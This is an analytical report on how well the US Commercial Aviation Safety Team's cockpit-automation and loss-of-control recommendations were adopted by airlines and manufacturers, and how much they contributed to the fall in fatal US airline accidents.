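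SE-202 covers fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces and can limit dangerous commands. According to the SE-202 plan, CAST's *Design* (2019), CAST asked manufacturers to say whether they intended to include bank-angle protection in new programmes. SE-202 went further than SE-32 because it sought a commitment from the manufacturers themselves, but only for future aircraft.

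### What could older aircraft have gained?

CAST knew it could not rely on new designs to meet its 2025 goal, so it asked manufacturers to study adding the features to types already flying. SE-204 covered current types without fly-by-wire, including the Boeing 737 and 767. SE-205 covered types no longer in production, such as the Boeing 757 and the Airbus A300-600, the type that crashed at Nagoya.

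The two plans, CAST's *ASA* (2018) for current types and CAST's *ASA* (2018) for out-of-production types, give the following estimates of how much each feature could reduce the risk of airplane state awareness accidents by 2025. (ASA stands for airplane state awareness.)

| Feature | Current types, new aircraft only | Current types, including retrofits | Out-of-production types, retrofits |
|---|---|---|---|
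| Low-speed alert | 0.7% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Bank alert and guidance | 1.0% | 6.6% | 3.9% |
| Energy cues on main display | 1.2% | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| Virtual daytime view with energy cues | 2.7% | 17.1% | 10.1% |
| All features | 5.9% | 34.0% | 21.3% |

Retrofits account for most of the potential benefit. Changing only newly built aircraft would have reached about 500 aircraft of current types, or 5 percent of the 2025 fleet. Adding retrofits would have raised this to about 2,900, or 32 percent. Including out-of-production types would have added another 2,000 aircraft, or 19 percent.

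The combined figures are probably too high. For current types with retrofits, the four separate reductions add up to almost exactly 34 percent, even though two of the features include the same energy cues and several could prevent the same accident. Still, the estimates show how much of the reduction CAST loses if it can change only new aircraft.

### Already fitted, or not feasible

Both studies ended in October 2018 with the manufacturers' answers. The manufacturers reported that they had already implemented the technologies on current types where feasible. Boeing, for example, had added a low-speed alert to the 737NG and 737 MAX. They also reported that low-speed alerts, bank-angle guidance and virtual daytime displays were all infeasible on out-of-production types. CAST had even suggested a cheaper low-speed alert for older cockpits, with a voice warning but no new display symbol.

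A manufacturer could call a feature "not feasible" for commercial as well as technical reasons. CAST's instructions for SE-205 allowed a manufacturer to end a study early if it expected too few aircraft to receive the feature to justify the development cost. This is a reasonable commercial test, since a company may never recover the cost of redesigning an aircraft it no longer sells. But passengers and airlines also benefit from the added safety, so a retrofit can be worthwhile for society and still lose money for the manufacturer. The plans give the manufacturers' conclusions but not the costs or market forecasts behind them.

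CAST had more success when the hardware was already in place. Under the original part of SE-192, airlines were to install low-speed alerts that manufacturers already offered. CAST's *Design* (2023), the plan for SE-192, estimated that at least 1,000 US aircraft were eligible and assumed that each would need only a software update taking about an hour. Rosenkrans reported that Boeing and Honeywell offered one such update and that some US airlines were adopting it by early 2015. CAST closed this part in April 2015, but the estimate of 1,000 covers aircraft that could have the alert and doesn't show how many received it.

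After the manufacturers turned down low-speed alerts for older types, CAST added a second part to SE-192 in December 2018. It wanted airlines, manufacturers and equipment suppliers to develop alerts for the models whose flight data showed the most stall warnings caused by falling speed. It estimated that designing and certifying an alert would cost $100,000 to $500,000 per model, and that installing it would take at most eight hours per aircraft. At that price, an alert would be worthwhile even if it prevented few crashes.

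Progress was still slow. In June 2023, CAST moved the deadline from June 2022 to December 2023. In September 2026, SKYbrary's *SE192* still listed the enhancement as under way, but the page dates from June 2023 and may be out of date.

Manufacturers have continued to improve their aircraft. In January 2025, Airbus described better alerts for approaching stalls, unreliable airspeed and excessive bank, three conditions that played a part in CAST's 18 events. It also described an autopilot that can hold level flight and heading after losing all its airspeed and altitude data. These advances address problems CAST identified, but Airbus may have developed them for its own reasons rather than because of CAST.

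### Research on what the automation is doing

The design enhancements for low speed and steep banks help pilots notice the results of automation confusion. CAST turned to research, under SE-208, to help pilots understand the automation itself. In 15 of the 18 events, crews lacked awareness of the state of the aircraft's systems, according to SKYbrary's *SE208*.

CAST wanted researchers to develop displays that show what the automated systems are doing, what they will do next, and which sensors they are relying on. It also wanted alerts that become more urgent when the crew has not responded correctly, and that warn of unusual autopilot or autothrottle inputs. Such a warning might have helped in the six events where the autopilot kept raising the nose as the aircraft slowed.

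SKYbrary listed SE-208 as completed by April 2025. Its aim was to develop the technology until manufacturers could certify and install it at a reasonable cost, so completing the research did not put new displays in cockpits. That would still require a new aircraft design or a retrofit that manufacturers consider worth developing.

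## Did airlines adopt the recommendations, and how would anyone know?

No public figures show how many US airlines adopted the model automation policy that CAST published in 2008. SKYbrary lists SE-30, the enhancement that led to the policy, as completed, but the only output on the SE-30 page is the report. The FAA has since asked airlines which enhancements they have put in place, under an order that keeps such information confidential. Federal auditors studied nine airlines in 2014 and 2015 and found that two discouraged pilots from flying by hand in normal conditions, although CAST had recommended the opposite.

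### An early warning about tracking

CAST began carrying out safety measures before it had a system for tracking them. It recognised the problem in September 1999, and in January 2000 a work group proposed a standing tracking team, apparently the forerunner of the measurement team. The team would report whether each project was on schedule and explain any delays. The work group wanted these reports to be brief so that CAST would not intrude on its members' internal planning.

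Between August 1999 and June 2000, the GAO reviewed Safer Skies, the FAA programme that included CAST's work. Its auditors interviewed government officials and many members of the steering committees, and checked whether projects were on schedule. They concluded that CAST could not judge progress from the tracking reports, which lacked detailed milestones and did not name the people responsible. The January 2000 report, for example, noted that the FAA had finished a plan for two programmes to obtain safety data. It gave none of the plan's deadlines, although both programmes had been delayed before.

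The auditors also found that the Department of Transportation had reported all the cabin safety work under Safer Skies as complete when some of it was unfinished. In April 2000, the planned material on passengers who interfere with the crew was still not in circulation or on the FAA's website. A committee separate from CAST had run the cabin safety work, and it had no tracking system.

Five Safer Skies teams had begun implementing their measures by then, but only the engine failure team had a usable way to tell whether its measures worked. The GAO pointed out that fatal airline accidents are too rare to show whether a single measure works. It suggested counting more common events that often come before a crash, such as unstable approaches.

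FAA officials agreed that tracking needed to improve, but they objected to the amount of detail the GAO wanted. They expected each organisation to keep its own detailed plan, and thought it unrealistic for a steering committee to review them all. The GAO accepted that members would keep the fullest records, but replied that CAST's revised system, which it saw in June 2000, still had no clear deadlines for the main commitments. The GAO was right about deadlines, because a committee cannot tell that a project is late without one.

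### Who was supposed to check

CAST's 2003 loss-of-control plans included deadlines. For SE-31, on advanced manoeuvres training, the Loss of Control Joint Safety Implementation Team put the FAA's flight standards office in overall charge. The Air Transport Association (ATA), the trade body for large airlines, led the work on the training itself. The months in this table run from CAST's final approval.

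| Month | Task | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Distribute an existing training aid on recovering from upsets | FAA |
| 24 | Put the training material online and publish a bulletin recommending it | FAA |
| 27, 30, 33 and 36 | Track adoption of the training | ATA |
| 36 | Publish research on simulators | FAA |

The project lead would report overall progress to CAST only "when requested". CAST used the same phrase in its plan for SE-32, on autoflight design.

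Information about the airlines themselves would come from two sources. The first was ATA, which would report how committed the airlines' flight operations and training departments were to training pilots, but this would not show that the training took place. ATA was also responsible for promoting the training to airlines, so it would be reporting on its own success.

The second source was the FAA's inspectors, who would measure ground and flight training during their normal work. This was cheap and spared airlines a special inspection. But the plan includes no form or scale for measuring the training, so two inspectors could judge the same course differently. The team also listed the risk that both airlines and inspectors "might ignore" the training material. If both did, CAST would lose its independent check on the airlines that most needed one.

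In response to these risks, the team said that many airlines already gave this kind of training and that cooperation between the FAA and industry would spread it. This may well have been true, but it makes adoption harder to interpret, because an airline that had trained its pilots in upset recovery since the 1990s would count towards SE-31's goal without having changed anything.

Some of the dates also conflict. The team wanted every Part 121 airline to include the material in its training within 24 months of approval, but the material was not due until month 24. Elsewhere, the plan allows airlines another 12 months, so an airline could be on schedule by one date and a year late by the other. ATA's last check fell in month 36, the later of the two deadlines, and the team assigned nobody to find out whether airlines continued the training after that. The FAA later made much of this training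 compulsory, which settled whether airlines adopted SE-31 but not whether they adopted SE-30.

### What "completed" means

Matthews reported in AeroSafety World that by October 2007 CAST had completed 40 of its 65 projects and was working on the other 25. It is hard to tell from this count how much had changed at airlines, because a project can end when one organisation delivers a document.

For example, the output of SE-30, according to SKYbrary, was a report that ATA "developed and distributed". Members of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) finished that work, but CAST had promised only to encourage airlines to adopt the report's policies. SE-30 would therefore be just as complete if an airline read the report and changed nothing.

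The advice can make a flight safer only if the airline puts it in its manuals, instructors teach it, and pilots remember it when the automation does something unexpected. A status of "completed" doesn't show whether any of these steps happened.

CAST could have measured the first step, a change in written policy, by repeating its 2008 review, in which a team checked 17 airlines' policies against a list of 51 practices. Collecting the same airlines' policies again in 2011 could have shown which practices had spread and which airlines had ignored the advice. No repeat has been published, and the joint working group's 2013 report did not compare airlines' policies with the earlier ones either.

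Even a complete set of manuals would not show what pilots do. Under SE-194, CAST asked airlines to assess how well their crews followed existing procedures. SKYbrary's *SE194* lists that enhancement as completed too, but that status cannot show whether crews then followed procedures more closely, which was one of the enhancement's aims.

### The FAA asks the airlines

In February 2005 the FAA issued an order, *Commercial Aviation Safety Team Safety Enhancements* (2005), that requires it to withhold from the public what airlines tell it about the enhancements they have adopted, even when someone requests the information under the Freedom of Information Act. The FAA said it wanted to encourage airlines to share this information.

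Nine years later, the agency set up a more systematic collection. In June 2014, the FAA's *Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) Voluntary Safety Enhancements (SE) Data Collection* (2014) announced that the agency would gather the status of each enhancement through questionnaires on WebOPSS, an online system it already used with airlines. When it later sought approval to renew the questionnaires, the FAA wrote that CAST had to know how widely airlines had adopted the enhancements in order to work out how much risk they had removed. CAST had published an estimate of the risk reduction in 2007, seven years before the online questionnaires began, so it must have relied on another source of information about adoption, such as reports from trade associations and inspectors.

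The questionnaires are simple. The FAA's *Commercial Aviation Safety Team Enhancements* (2014) includes the form for SE-26, on standard operating procedures. The form lists topics, including "Use of Automation", and the airline marks "yes" or "no" to show whether it has a procedure for each. The airline can also add comments and, for its own use, a reference to its manual. Completing the form is voluntary.

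An airline that had copied CAST's model policy word for word would answer "yes" on this form, but so would one that told its pilots to use as much automation as possible, because both have a procedure. The form suits SE-26, which calls for airlines to have procedures on each topic, but it would not measure adoption of SE-30. For that, the FAA would have to ask about specific advice, such as whether the airline tells a confused pilot to revert to a more direct level of automation.

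Airlines that skip the questionnaire also make the adoption rate uncertain. If 50 of 80 airlines replied and 45 of them answered yes, the rate would be 90 percent among those that replied, but it could be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent among all 80. Airlines with the least to report are probably the least likely to fill in a voluntary form, so the true figure would tend to be nearer the bottom of that range.

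### What auditors found at nine airlines

The most detailed outside check was the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (2016). The inspector general audits the FAA, and two senior members of the House transportation committee had requested this review after several accidents, including the crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 at San Francisco in July 2013.

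The auditors wanted to know how the FAA made sure that pilots could monitor the automation and still fly by hand. They did not set out to measure adoption of CAST's enhancements, but CAST had given advice on both skills, and the auditors could see documents that the public cannot.

They chose nine of 81 airlines at random, ranging from United to small charter and cargo operators. They interviewed managers at all nine and pilots at eight, and spoke to the FAA teams that oversee each airline. They also reviewed 19 of the 24 plans for these airlines' initial simulator training, and left out the other five because they were not comparable.

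| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Simulator training plans that specifically mentioned pilot monitoring | 5 of 19 |
| Airlines that covered monitoring in crew resource management lessons | 8 of 9 |
| Airlines that analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot | 2 of 9 |
| Airlines that discouraged manual flying in normal conditions | 2 of 9 |
| Airlines whose initial simulator training specified time for manual flying | 0 of 9 |

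Most airlines taught something about monitoring, but usually as part of general lessons on teamwork and leadership. The auditors did not consider this enough. They cited the investigation of the 2009 Colgan Air crash, which found that the crew had needed specific training in active monitoring and that the airline's teamwork course had not provided it.

Airlines had until the end of 2018 to train their pilots under SE-199, CAST's enhancement on monitoring, so the low count of training plans doesn't show that they failed to adopt it. The findings on manual flying are better evidence of whether airlines followed the recommendations, because the model policy had encouraged manual practice since 2008 and the FAA had repeated the advice in a safety alert in January 2013.

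One airline told its pilots to "fly the aircraft with the highest level of automation" and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. Senior managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments, so the policy allowed little manual flying even though it seemed to follow the FAA's recommendation. An airline like this could truthfully report that it had a policy on manual flying. The auditors discovered the problem only because they asked a follow-up question.

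Another airline encouraged crews to use full automation in the simulator. A pilot who conducted evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most pilots being tested switched on the autopilot as soon as they could, to avoid making mistakes. Tests that allow this give the FAA little evidence of whether pilots can fly without the autopilot.

Nine airlines are too few for precise estimates. If two of nine discouraged manual flying, the share among all 81 could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 percent to more than half. The auditors also counted airlines rather than flights, so a small charter company had the same weight as United. The sample shows that some airlines had not taken up the advice, but not how common they were.

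The interviews also cast doubt on CAST's plan to rely on inspectors. FAA inspectors told the auditors that they did not know how to assess whether a pilot was monitoring the aircraft, apart from listening for the required callouts. They also had no guidance on judging whether pilots got enough manual flying practice. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found that the FAA had not checked whether airlines had increased manual flying since the 2013 safety alert. The FAA estimated that airline pilots used automation 90 percent of the time, but senior officials said there was no industry-wide analysis to confirm that figure.

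### How the FAA replied

The auditors recommended that the FAA define measures airlines could use to train and evaluate pilots in monitoring. They also recommended that it develop standards for judging whether pilots had enough chances to maintain and demonstrate their manual flying skills.

In its December 2015 reply, the FAA partly accepted the first recommendation. It promised guidance by the end of January 2017 on what a monitoring pilot should do, but rejected using metrics as the basis for training. It accepted the second recommendation and said its 2013 pilot training rule already addressed it by requiring more manual flying exercises.

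Neither answer satisfied the auditors, who left both recommendations open. They wanted tasks that an examiner could score, because they feared that pilots would neglect a skill that nobody tested. They also noted that the FAA had not explained how it knew the new exercises would be enough. The FAA was reasonably worried about metrics, since pilots may learn to satisfy the measure, for instance by making every callout without thinking. But without any measure, neither the FAA nor CAST can tell whether monitoring has improved.

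ACT ARC (2019), a committee of airline training experts that advises the FAA, also noted that recent FAA rules and guidance on energy management and manual flying might not have taken full effect at airlines. It recommended that the FAA monitor data to find out whether the rules and guidance were working.

### How the model policy spread abroad

The model policy is easier to trace outside the United States, because foreign regulators published their versions. These documents show which regulators used the text but, like the American report, they don't show whether any airline changed its manual.

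In September 2012 RASG-PA, a regional safety group for the Americas, sent out the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's sample policy as a model circular, with blanks for the name of each national authority, and encouraged governments and airlines to "consider adopting its contents". Loss of control had been the most common type of accident in the region for ten years, so the subject was a sensible choice. But parts of the text were already out of date. The circular attributes its 50 incidents to "the last 5 years of data", but CAST had drawn them from flights no later than 2006.

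The group reissued the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's sample policy in November 2022, explaining that recent studies suggested the problem was "still present to some degree". It did not report how many airlines had adopted the policy after 2012. Without that number, nobody can tell whether the first circular failed to reach airlines or reached them and did not work. The group could solve the first problem by promoting the same policy harder, but would need a better policy to solve the second.

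A template circular for the Asia-Pacific region, also based on the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's 2008 report, states that it does not change any legal requirement or set a minimum standard. It adds some advice not found in the report, such as the pilots' rule to "aviate, navigate, and communicate", in that order. In July 2016 Sri Lanka's aviation authority attached a version of the circular, which cites the team's report, to one of its general directives.

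Singapore gave the material more legal weight. In a circular that took effect in October 2018, CAAS linked it to a specific regulation and offered it as guidance on how airlines can show that they comply. An airline there may propose another method, but it must still comply with the regulation.

Thailand then borrowed from Singapore. In January 2023, the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT) published *Guidance Material for Mode Awareness and Energy State Management Aspects of Flight Deck Automation*, which lists only Thailand's own requirements for airlines and Singapore's circular as references. It keeps the central instruction to revert to a more direct level of automation. But its list of advice on choosing a level omits a warning in the Pan American and Asia-Pacific versions against habitually trying to solve an automation problem at the same level. CAST's review team had found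 that warning in only two of 17 American policies, so it was among the advice that airlines most needed.

These later versions also keep ideas that CAST's working group had revised in 2013. The 2022 Pan American advisory still has the 2008 structure and does not list the 2013 report among its references. Regulators can copy a model policy quickly and with little effort, but CAST has no way to recall the old version when its advice changes.

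China made a broader commitment. Matthews wrote in AeroSafety World that by December 2007 it had agreed to implement 27 CAST enhancements and had incorporated many of CAST's recommendations into its latest aviation regulations. He did not list the 27, but they could not have included the finished model policy, which came out eight months later. CAST's recommendations are voluntary, but Chinese airlines have to follow those that are in the regulations.

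### Is the secrecy worth it?

Confidentiality benefits CAST. If an airline admits that it has not adopted an enhancement, lawyers for the victims of a later crash could use that admission to argue that it ignored a known danger. The questionnaire is voluntary, so an airline that feared publication could stop answering.

The case for secrecy is strongest for reports of pilots' mistakes and for flight records, because CAST would probably lose access to them if they were made public. The case is weaker for an airline's decisions about its own manual. No pilot risks punishment if the public learns that an airline has no policy on mode awareness, and publicity might push the airline to write one.

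An airline that ignores a CAST recommendation faces little outside pressure. Passengers cannot compare airlines, and researchers cannot test whether airlines that adopted an enhancement had fewer incidents than those that did not. Since 2018, FAA inspectors have been able to ask an airline how it considered the risks that CAST identified. This is an improvement, but it does not give the public any figures.

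CAST could publish totals without breaching confidentiality, since a statement that 60 of 81 airlines had adopted SE-30 would not identify any of them. More detailed tables would need more care, because only a few US airlines are very large and a reader might recognise one from its fleet or size. Confidentiality therefore doesn't explain why there is no public total, although it does explain why there is no public list of the airlines that adopted the policy.

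Totals from a voluntary questionnaire would still depend on what airlines chose to report. The inspector general's audit suggests a way to check them. The auditors listed the nine airlines they visited but did not reveal which had discouraged manual flying, so they could publish useful findings without exposing any one company. A larger audit of this kind would give a much better estimate, since a random sample of 30 of the 81 airlines could show the share that had adopted a policy to within about 15 percentage points.

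## How much of the fall in fatal accidents is due to the team's work?

US airline travel became much safer after CAST began its work, and CAST probably deserves part of the credit, but nobody has shown how much. People often cite two figures as evidence of its success. The 73 percent figure is an estimate of what CAST's plan should have achieved, and the 83 percent figure is a measured fall in risk that had several causes.

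### An estimate and a measurement

Matthews reported in AeroSafety World that the 73 percent figure is the measurement team's estimate, based on its expert scores, of how much risk CAST's work had removed by the end of fiscal year 2007. The accidents in the chart behind this estimate happened between 1987 and 2000. The team did not count later crashes, so it could have reached 73 percent even if US airlines had become more dangerous after 2000.

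Matthews blurred the difference when he began his article by writing that the risk of fatal accidents had declined by 73 percent, and only later said that the number came from the measurement team's estimate.

US fatality risk fell 83 percent from 1998 to 2008. The FAA attributed the fall to CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", without saying how much each contributed. US airlines had almost no deaths in 1998 itself, so the agency presumably compared averages over several years, but it did not specify which years.

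The official test of the ten-year goal was a third measure, fatal accidents per 100,000 departures. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Percentage of Performance Targets Met or Not Met*, the average for the three years to 2007 was 0.022, against a target of 0.010. Since the target was an 80 percent cut, the starting rate must have been about 0.050, and the actual fall was about 56 percent. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported a 65 percent fall at the time, but the rates it printed went from one accident in nearly 2 million departures to one in 4.5 million, which is also a fall of less than 60 percent.

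| Figure | What fell | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | Risk that CAST's plan should have removed | To September 2007 | Expert scores |
| 83% | Fatality risk | 1998 to 2008 | Accident record |
| About 56% | Fatal accidents per departure | 1994–1996 to 2005–2007 | Accident record |
| 95% | Deaths per 100 million passengers | About 20 years to 2018 | Accident record |

The accident rate probably fell less than fatality risk because the rate counts every fatal accident equally. The only fatal accident in the first nine months of 2007 happened on the ground in Mississippi, where a mechanic fell while closing the door of a chartered Boeing 737. His death counts as much as the loss of a full airliner in the official rate, but very little in fatality risk.

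### Starting from the worst years

The starting rate was based on data from 1994 to 1996, according to the FAA's *Portfolio of Goals Fiscal Year 2004* (2004). Those years include most of the cluster of crashes that led the White House to set the goal.

Even if the underlying risk of fatal accidents stays constant, there will be good and bad runs of years by chance. A government that acts after a bad run will usually see better results afterwards, whether or not its actions have any effect. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

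The size of the fall depends on the starting rate. The White House commission gave a rate of 0.3 fatal accidents per million departures, or 0.030 per 100,000, and the 2007 rate is only 27 percent below that. This is a rough comparison, not a corrected estimate, because the commission and the FAA may have counted different kinds of flights. CAST's own accident set originally covered ten years, 1987 to 1996, so a short run of bad years affects it less, but CAST used it to score its plan, not to measure the fall.

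The end of the period covered by the 83 percent figure was also unusually safe. The FAA's *2007 Annual Performance Report* records no airline passenger deaths in 2007. In February 2009, just after the period ended, a Colgan Air turboprop crashed, killing all 49 people on board and a man on the ground, according to the Sentinel-Tribune's *It’s never been safer to fly; deaths at record low*.

### Four accidents between success and failure

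The fatal accident rate depends on very few accidents. According to ICAO, only 15 scheduled US domestic jet flights had fatal accidents in the 20 years from 1987 to 2006. The official measure also covers cargo, charter and commuter flights, but it still counts few accidents. Defense Daily's *To make an intractable problem go away* reports that the target for fiscal 2004 allowed three fatal accidents and that two occurred.

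That target implies roughly 11 million departures a year. At that level of traffic, the 2007 rate represents about seven fatal accidents in three years, and the target would have allowed about three, so CAST's members missed their ten-year goal by about four accidents. For fiscal 2006, FlightGlobal reported a rate of 0.020 against a goal of 0.018 after accidents at Chicago Midway and Lexington, Kentucky, a difference of less than one accident over three years.

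At the starting rate, there would be about 17 accidents in three years. If the counts vary around the true rate only by chance, a fall from 17 to seven is consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from almost nothing to about 85 percent. The accident rate up to 2007 is therefore not enough on its own to show that the goal was nearly met, or even that flying had become much safer.

The years since then are much stronger evidence that safety improved. At the pace of 1987 to 2006, scheduled domestic jets would have had about 12 more fatal accidents in the 16 years after the Colgan crash. But no US passenger airline had a crash that killed everyone on board between that one and January 2025. The FAA's *Reduce Aviation Fatalities* (2021) lists between one and six deaths a year from fiscal 2014 to 2020. Luck can't plausibly explain such a long run, so the underlying risk must have fallen, though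 these figures don't show why.

### Was it safer everywhere?

Flying also became safer outside the United States. The worldwide accident rate fell by 44 percent, from 1.34 to 0.75 per million flights, in the ten years from 1998, according to TradeArabia's *World air fatalities drop 20pc* (2008), which reported figures from IATA, the international airlines' association. IATA (2008) counted Western-built jets destroyed or damaged beyond repair, so its rate is not the same measure as the US fatal accident rate.

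If the US rate had followed the world's, it would have dropped from 0.050 to 0.028. It actually fell to 0.022, so only about a fifth of the US fall would be due to anything particular to the United States. This is a crude calculation, and the result depends on the year in which the comparison ends. Ending it in 2006, when the worldwide rate was only 0.65, makes that share smaller.

Countries similar to the United States make a better comparison, and some of them did just as well. In 2007, FlightGlobal reported that no major airline in Western Europe, North America or Australasia had suffered a fatal jet accident since November 2001. European and Australian airlines were not the main target of CAST's plan, so their record suggests that causes shared by these regions, such as better aircraft, contributed to the fall in accidents.

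Other figures favour the United States. According to AVweb's *Some Say FAA Safety Goals Achieved*, over about the same decade the risk of death fell from one in 6 million to one in 8 million in developed countries, a reduction of only a quarter. It fell by three quarters in developing countries, where the risk had been much higher. But a single large crash, such as that of American Airlines Flight 587 in New York in 2001, which killed 265 people, can change the result for developed countries as a group.

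International comparisons can also understate CAST's effect. CAST had European members, and China had agreed to implement some of its enhancements. If CAST made flying safer abroad, subtracting the worldwide trend also subtracts part of CAST's effect.

The longer record is just as ambiguous. Werfelman's *80 Years of Aviation Safety* reports that the fatal accident rate for commercial jets fell from more than 35 per million departures in 1959 to less than five in 1969, before CAST existed, so large improvements can happen without a partnership like it. But the White House commission found that US progress had stalled for two decades before 1997. CAST is one of several possible explanations for the new fall that followed.

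New aircraft are another explanation for the fall. The newest generation of airliners has the lowest fatal accident rate, according to Airbus' *Fatal Accidents*. Airbus sells these aircraft, and airlines that can afford them may also spend more on training and maintenance, so the design may not account for the whole difference. If US airlines replaced 4 percent of their fleet each year and the new aircraft were half as risky, ten years of replacement would cut total risk by about 20 percent, which is substantial but well short of the 83 percent fall.

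### How much could the automation work have added?

Very little of the improvement before 2009 can have come from CAST's work on automation. The SE-30 team published its model automation policy in August 2008, 11 months after the period for the 73 percent estimate ended and a few months before the period for the 83 percent figure ended. Airlines still had to put the policy into practice.

The two 2003 enhancements on autoflight and display design could not have contributed either, since CAST's team had scored them at zero for 2007. Advanced manoeuvres training, which had scored much higher, may have helped crews recover after losing control, but it was not mainly about understanding the automation.

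Earlier automation advice from airlines and their trade association may have contributed to the 1998–2008 improvement, but SE-30 cannot take credit for that.

The model policy and the later training in monitoring may have prevented some accidents after 2008. The overall accident record cannot show whether they did, because investigators classify crashes by what happened to the aircraft, such as loss of control, rather than by whether the pilots had misunderstood a mode. The record also does not include accidents that were avoided because a co-pilot noticed the wrong mode.

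### How the second goal ended

After missing its accident-rate target in 2006 and 2007, the FAA changed the measure. In fiscal 2008 it began counting deaths per 100 million people on board. The FAA's *Portfolio of Goals FY 2008* (2008) set a limit of 8.88 for the first year, to be halved by 2025. The agency said the new measure was easy to understand and reflected the risk to an individual traveller. The argument is reasonable, particularly because the old measure treated a fall from a parked aircraft like a crash.

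But the limits were very loose. The FAA's *FY09 Portfolio of Goals* lists the 2008 limit as 8.7 and the preliminary result as 0.4. The rate was already less than a tenth of the 4.4 that the agency hoped to reach 17 years later.

| Fiscal year | Limit | Actual deaths per 100 million on board |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| 2016 | 6.7 | 0.6 |
| 2017 | 6.4 | 0.3 |
| 2018 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| 2019 | 5.9 | 0.65 |
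| 2020 | 5.7 | 0.76 |
| 2025 | 4.4 | About 6 to 7 (estimate) |

The 2020 limit was 51 deaths, so the FAA could have met it even with another crash like Colgan's, which killed 50 people, if nobody else had died that year. The FAA probably set the limits this high to allow for an occasional crash, so meeting them in a year without one is weak evidence that safety improved.

On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. The collision killed 67 people, 64 of them on the airliner, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Strategic Plan FY 2026–2030*. Airlines would have had to carry more than 1.5 billion people that year for 67 deaths to stay within the limit of 4.4 per 100 million people on board. The 2020 limit implies that the FAA expected about 900 million people in 2020, and even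 with 1 billion on board the rate would be 6.7. By this calculation, the FAA missed its target in the final year. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *FY 2026 Annual Performance Plan* (2025) rounded the fiscal 2024 result to zero.

CAST's own goal was slightly different. It aimed to halve fatality risk from "the 2010 numbers" by 2025, but Hylander did not give those numbers in AeroSafety World. CAST expresses fatality risk in full planeloads, so the Washington collision probably counts as one, since everyone on the airliner died. In November 2025, a UPS cargo jet crashed on takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky, killing its three crew members and at least 11 people on the ground. That crash would probably count as a second planeload, even though far fewer people were on board.

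Whether CAST met its goal therefore depends on which years are compared. The average for 2000–2022 was about 0.6 planeloads a year. Two planeloads in 2025 alone would be more than three times that average, but two over the five years from 2021 to 2025 would be 0.4 a year, a third below it. Neither comparison tests the goal exactly, because 2010 may have been better or worse than the average.

Worldwide results for 2025 were just as hard to interpret. According to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*, the fatal accident rate fell by 60 percent from 2024, while deaths rose from 296 to 387. IATA (2026) reported one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, a 38 percent fall in the rate. Even if the US had clearly met the second goal, its result would have had to be compared with these worldwide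 trends.

### What causes the remaining risk

CAST's chart for 1987 to 2000 ranked loss of control in flight first and flying an airworthy aircraft into the ground second. Its *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* ranked failures of aircraft systems other than the engines first, loss of control second and flight into the ground third, followed by abnormal runway contact (such as a hard landing) and fire.

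The later chart covers 65 accidents, with fatality risk equal to 13.9 full planeloads. Some of those accidents destroyed or badly damaged an aircraft without killing anyone. Because the total is so small, one crash that kills everyone on board accounts for about 7 percent of it, enough to change the order of the categories.

Loss of control fell from first to second place between the two charts, which is consistent with CAST's work having helped but is only weak evidence that it did. A category can drop in rank because another grows. The two charts also overlap in 2000, and the second begins well before CAST finished its first loss-of-control plans.

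Midair collisions appear in the earlier chart but not in the later one. CAST had assigned a team to remaining risks that included midair collisions. In 2025, one caused the largest loss of life in a US airline accident since 2001. The risk had evidently remained, even though it was absent from 23 years of accident data. The collision is not evidence for or against CAST's automation advice, which addressed a different danger.

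### The case for CAST and the case for doubt

The best argument that the team's work helped is that progress in reducing fatal accidents resumed after a long plateau and lasted. CAST also concentrated on the types of accident that killed the most people, and the FAA reported in 2018 that several traditional causes of these accidents had almost disappeared. Years of work on these problems by airlines, manufacturers and regulators very likely contributed something to the fall.

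Two smaller examples make the argument more convincing, because in each CAST acted on one specific problem and something closely connected with it improved. Cockpit terrain warnings sometimes sounded when the aircraft was in no danger, and pilots were learning to ignore them. Shared ASIAS flight data helped analysts find out why, CAST adopted two enhancements, and reports of false warnings fell. Matthews also wrote that turbulence accidents appeared to decline after CAST's turbulence projects began in 2003.

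Even if all this is true, CAST may not have caused most of the fall. The official baseline came from unusually bad years, safety also improved abroad, and airlines were buying better aircraft. Some of the measures to stop aircraft flying into the ground were mandatory. There are also no reliable public figures on which airlines adopted which enhancements, so even if accidents fell right after CAST issued its advice, that would not show that the advice caused the fall.

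CAST's work probably explains some of the fall in fatal accidents, but the case for any specific percentage is weak. The evidence is weaker for its automation work than for CAST as a whole, because most of the improvement came before the model policy and no public measure tracks mode confusion.

### Evidence that could settle it

The most useful test would compare airlines that adopted an enhancement at different times. Suppose dangerously low speeds occur on one in 10,000 flights. An airline with 500,000 flights a year would record about 50 such events. If the number fell to 25 after new training, but did not change at airlines that had not yet introduced it, this would be good evidence that the training worked. Researchers would not have to wait for a crash, and they could remove the airlines' names before publishing the results.

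Most of the flight data needed for such a test exist. By 2018, ASIAS was receiving safety data from operators responsible for 99 percent of US commercial airline operations, and the FAA said CAST could use the data to evaluate its safety measures. Researchers would also need to know when each airline changed its training or manuals.

Mode confusion would be harder to study than low speed. Flight recorders capture which autoflight modes are active but may not capture which buttons pilots press, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation—Report 2* (2024). An analyst may not be able to tell whether a pilot selected a mode or the system changed to it automatically. A button press that had no effect, one of the clearest signs of confusion, may leave no record. Pilots' confidential reports could fill some of these gaps if analysts could match them to the flight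 data.

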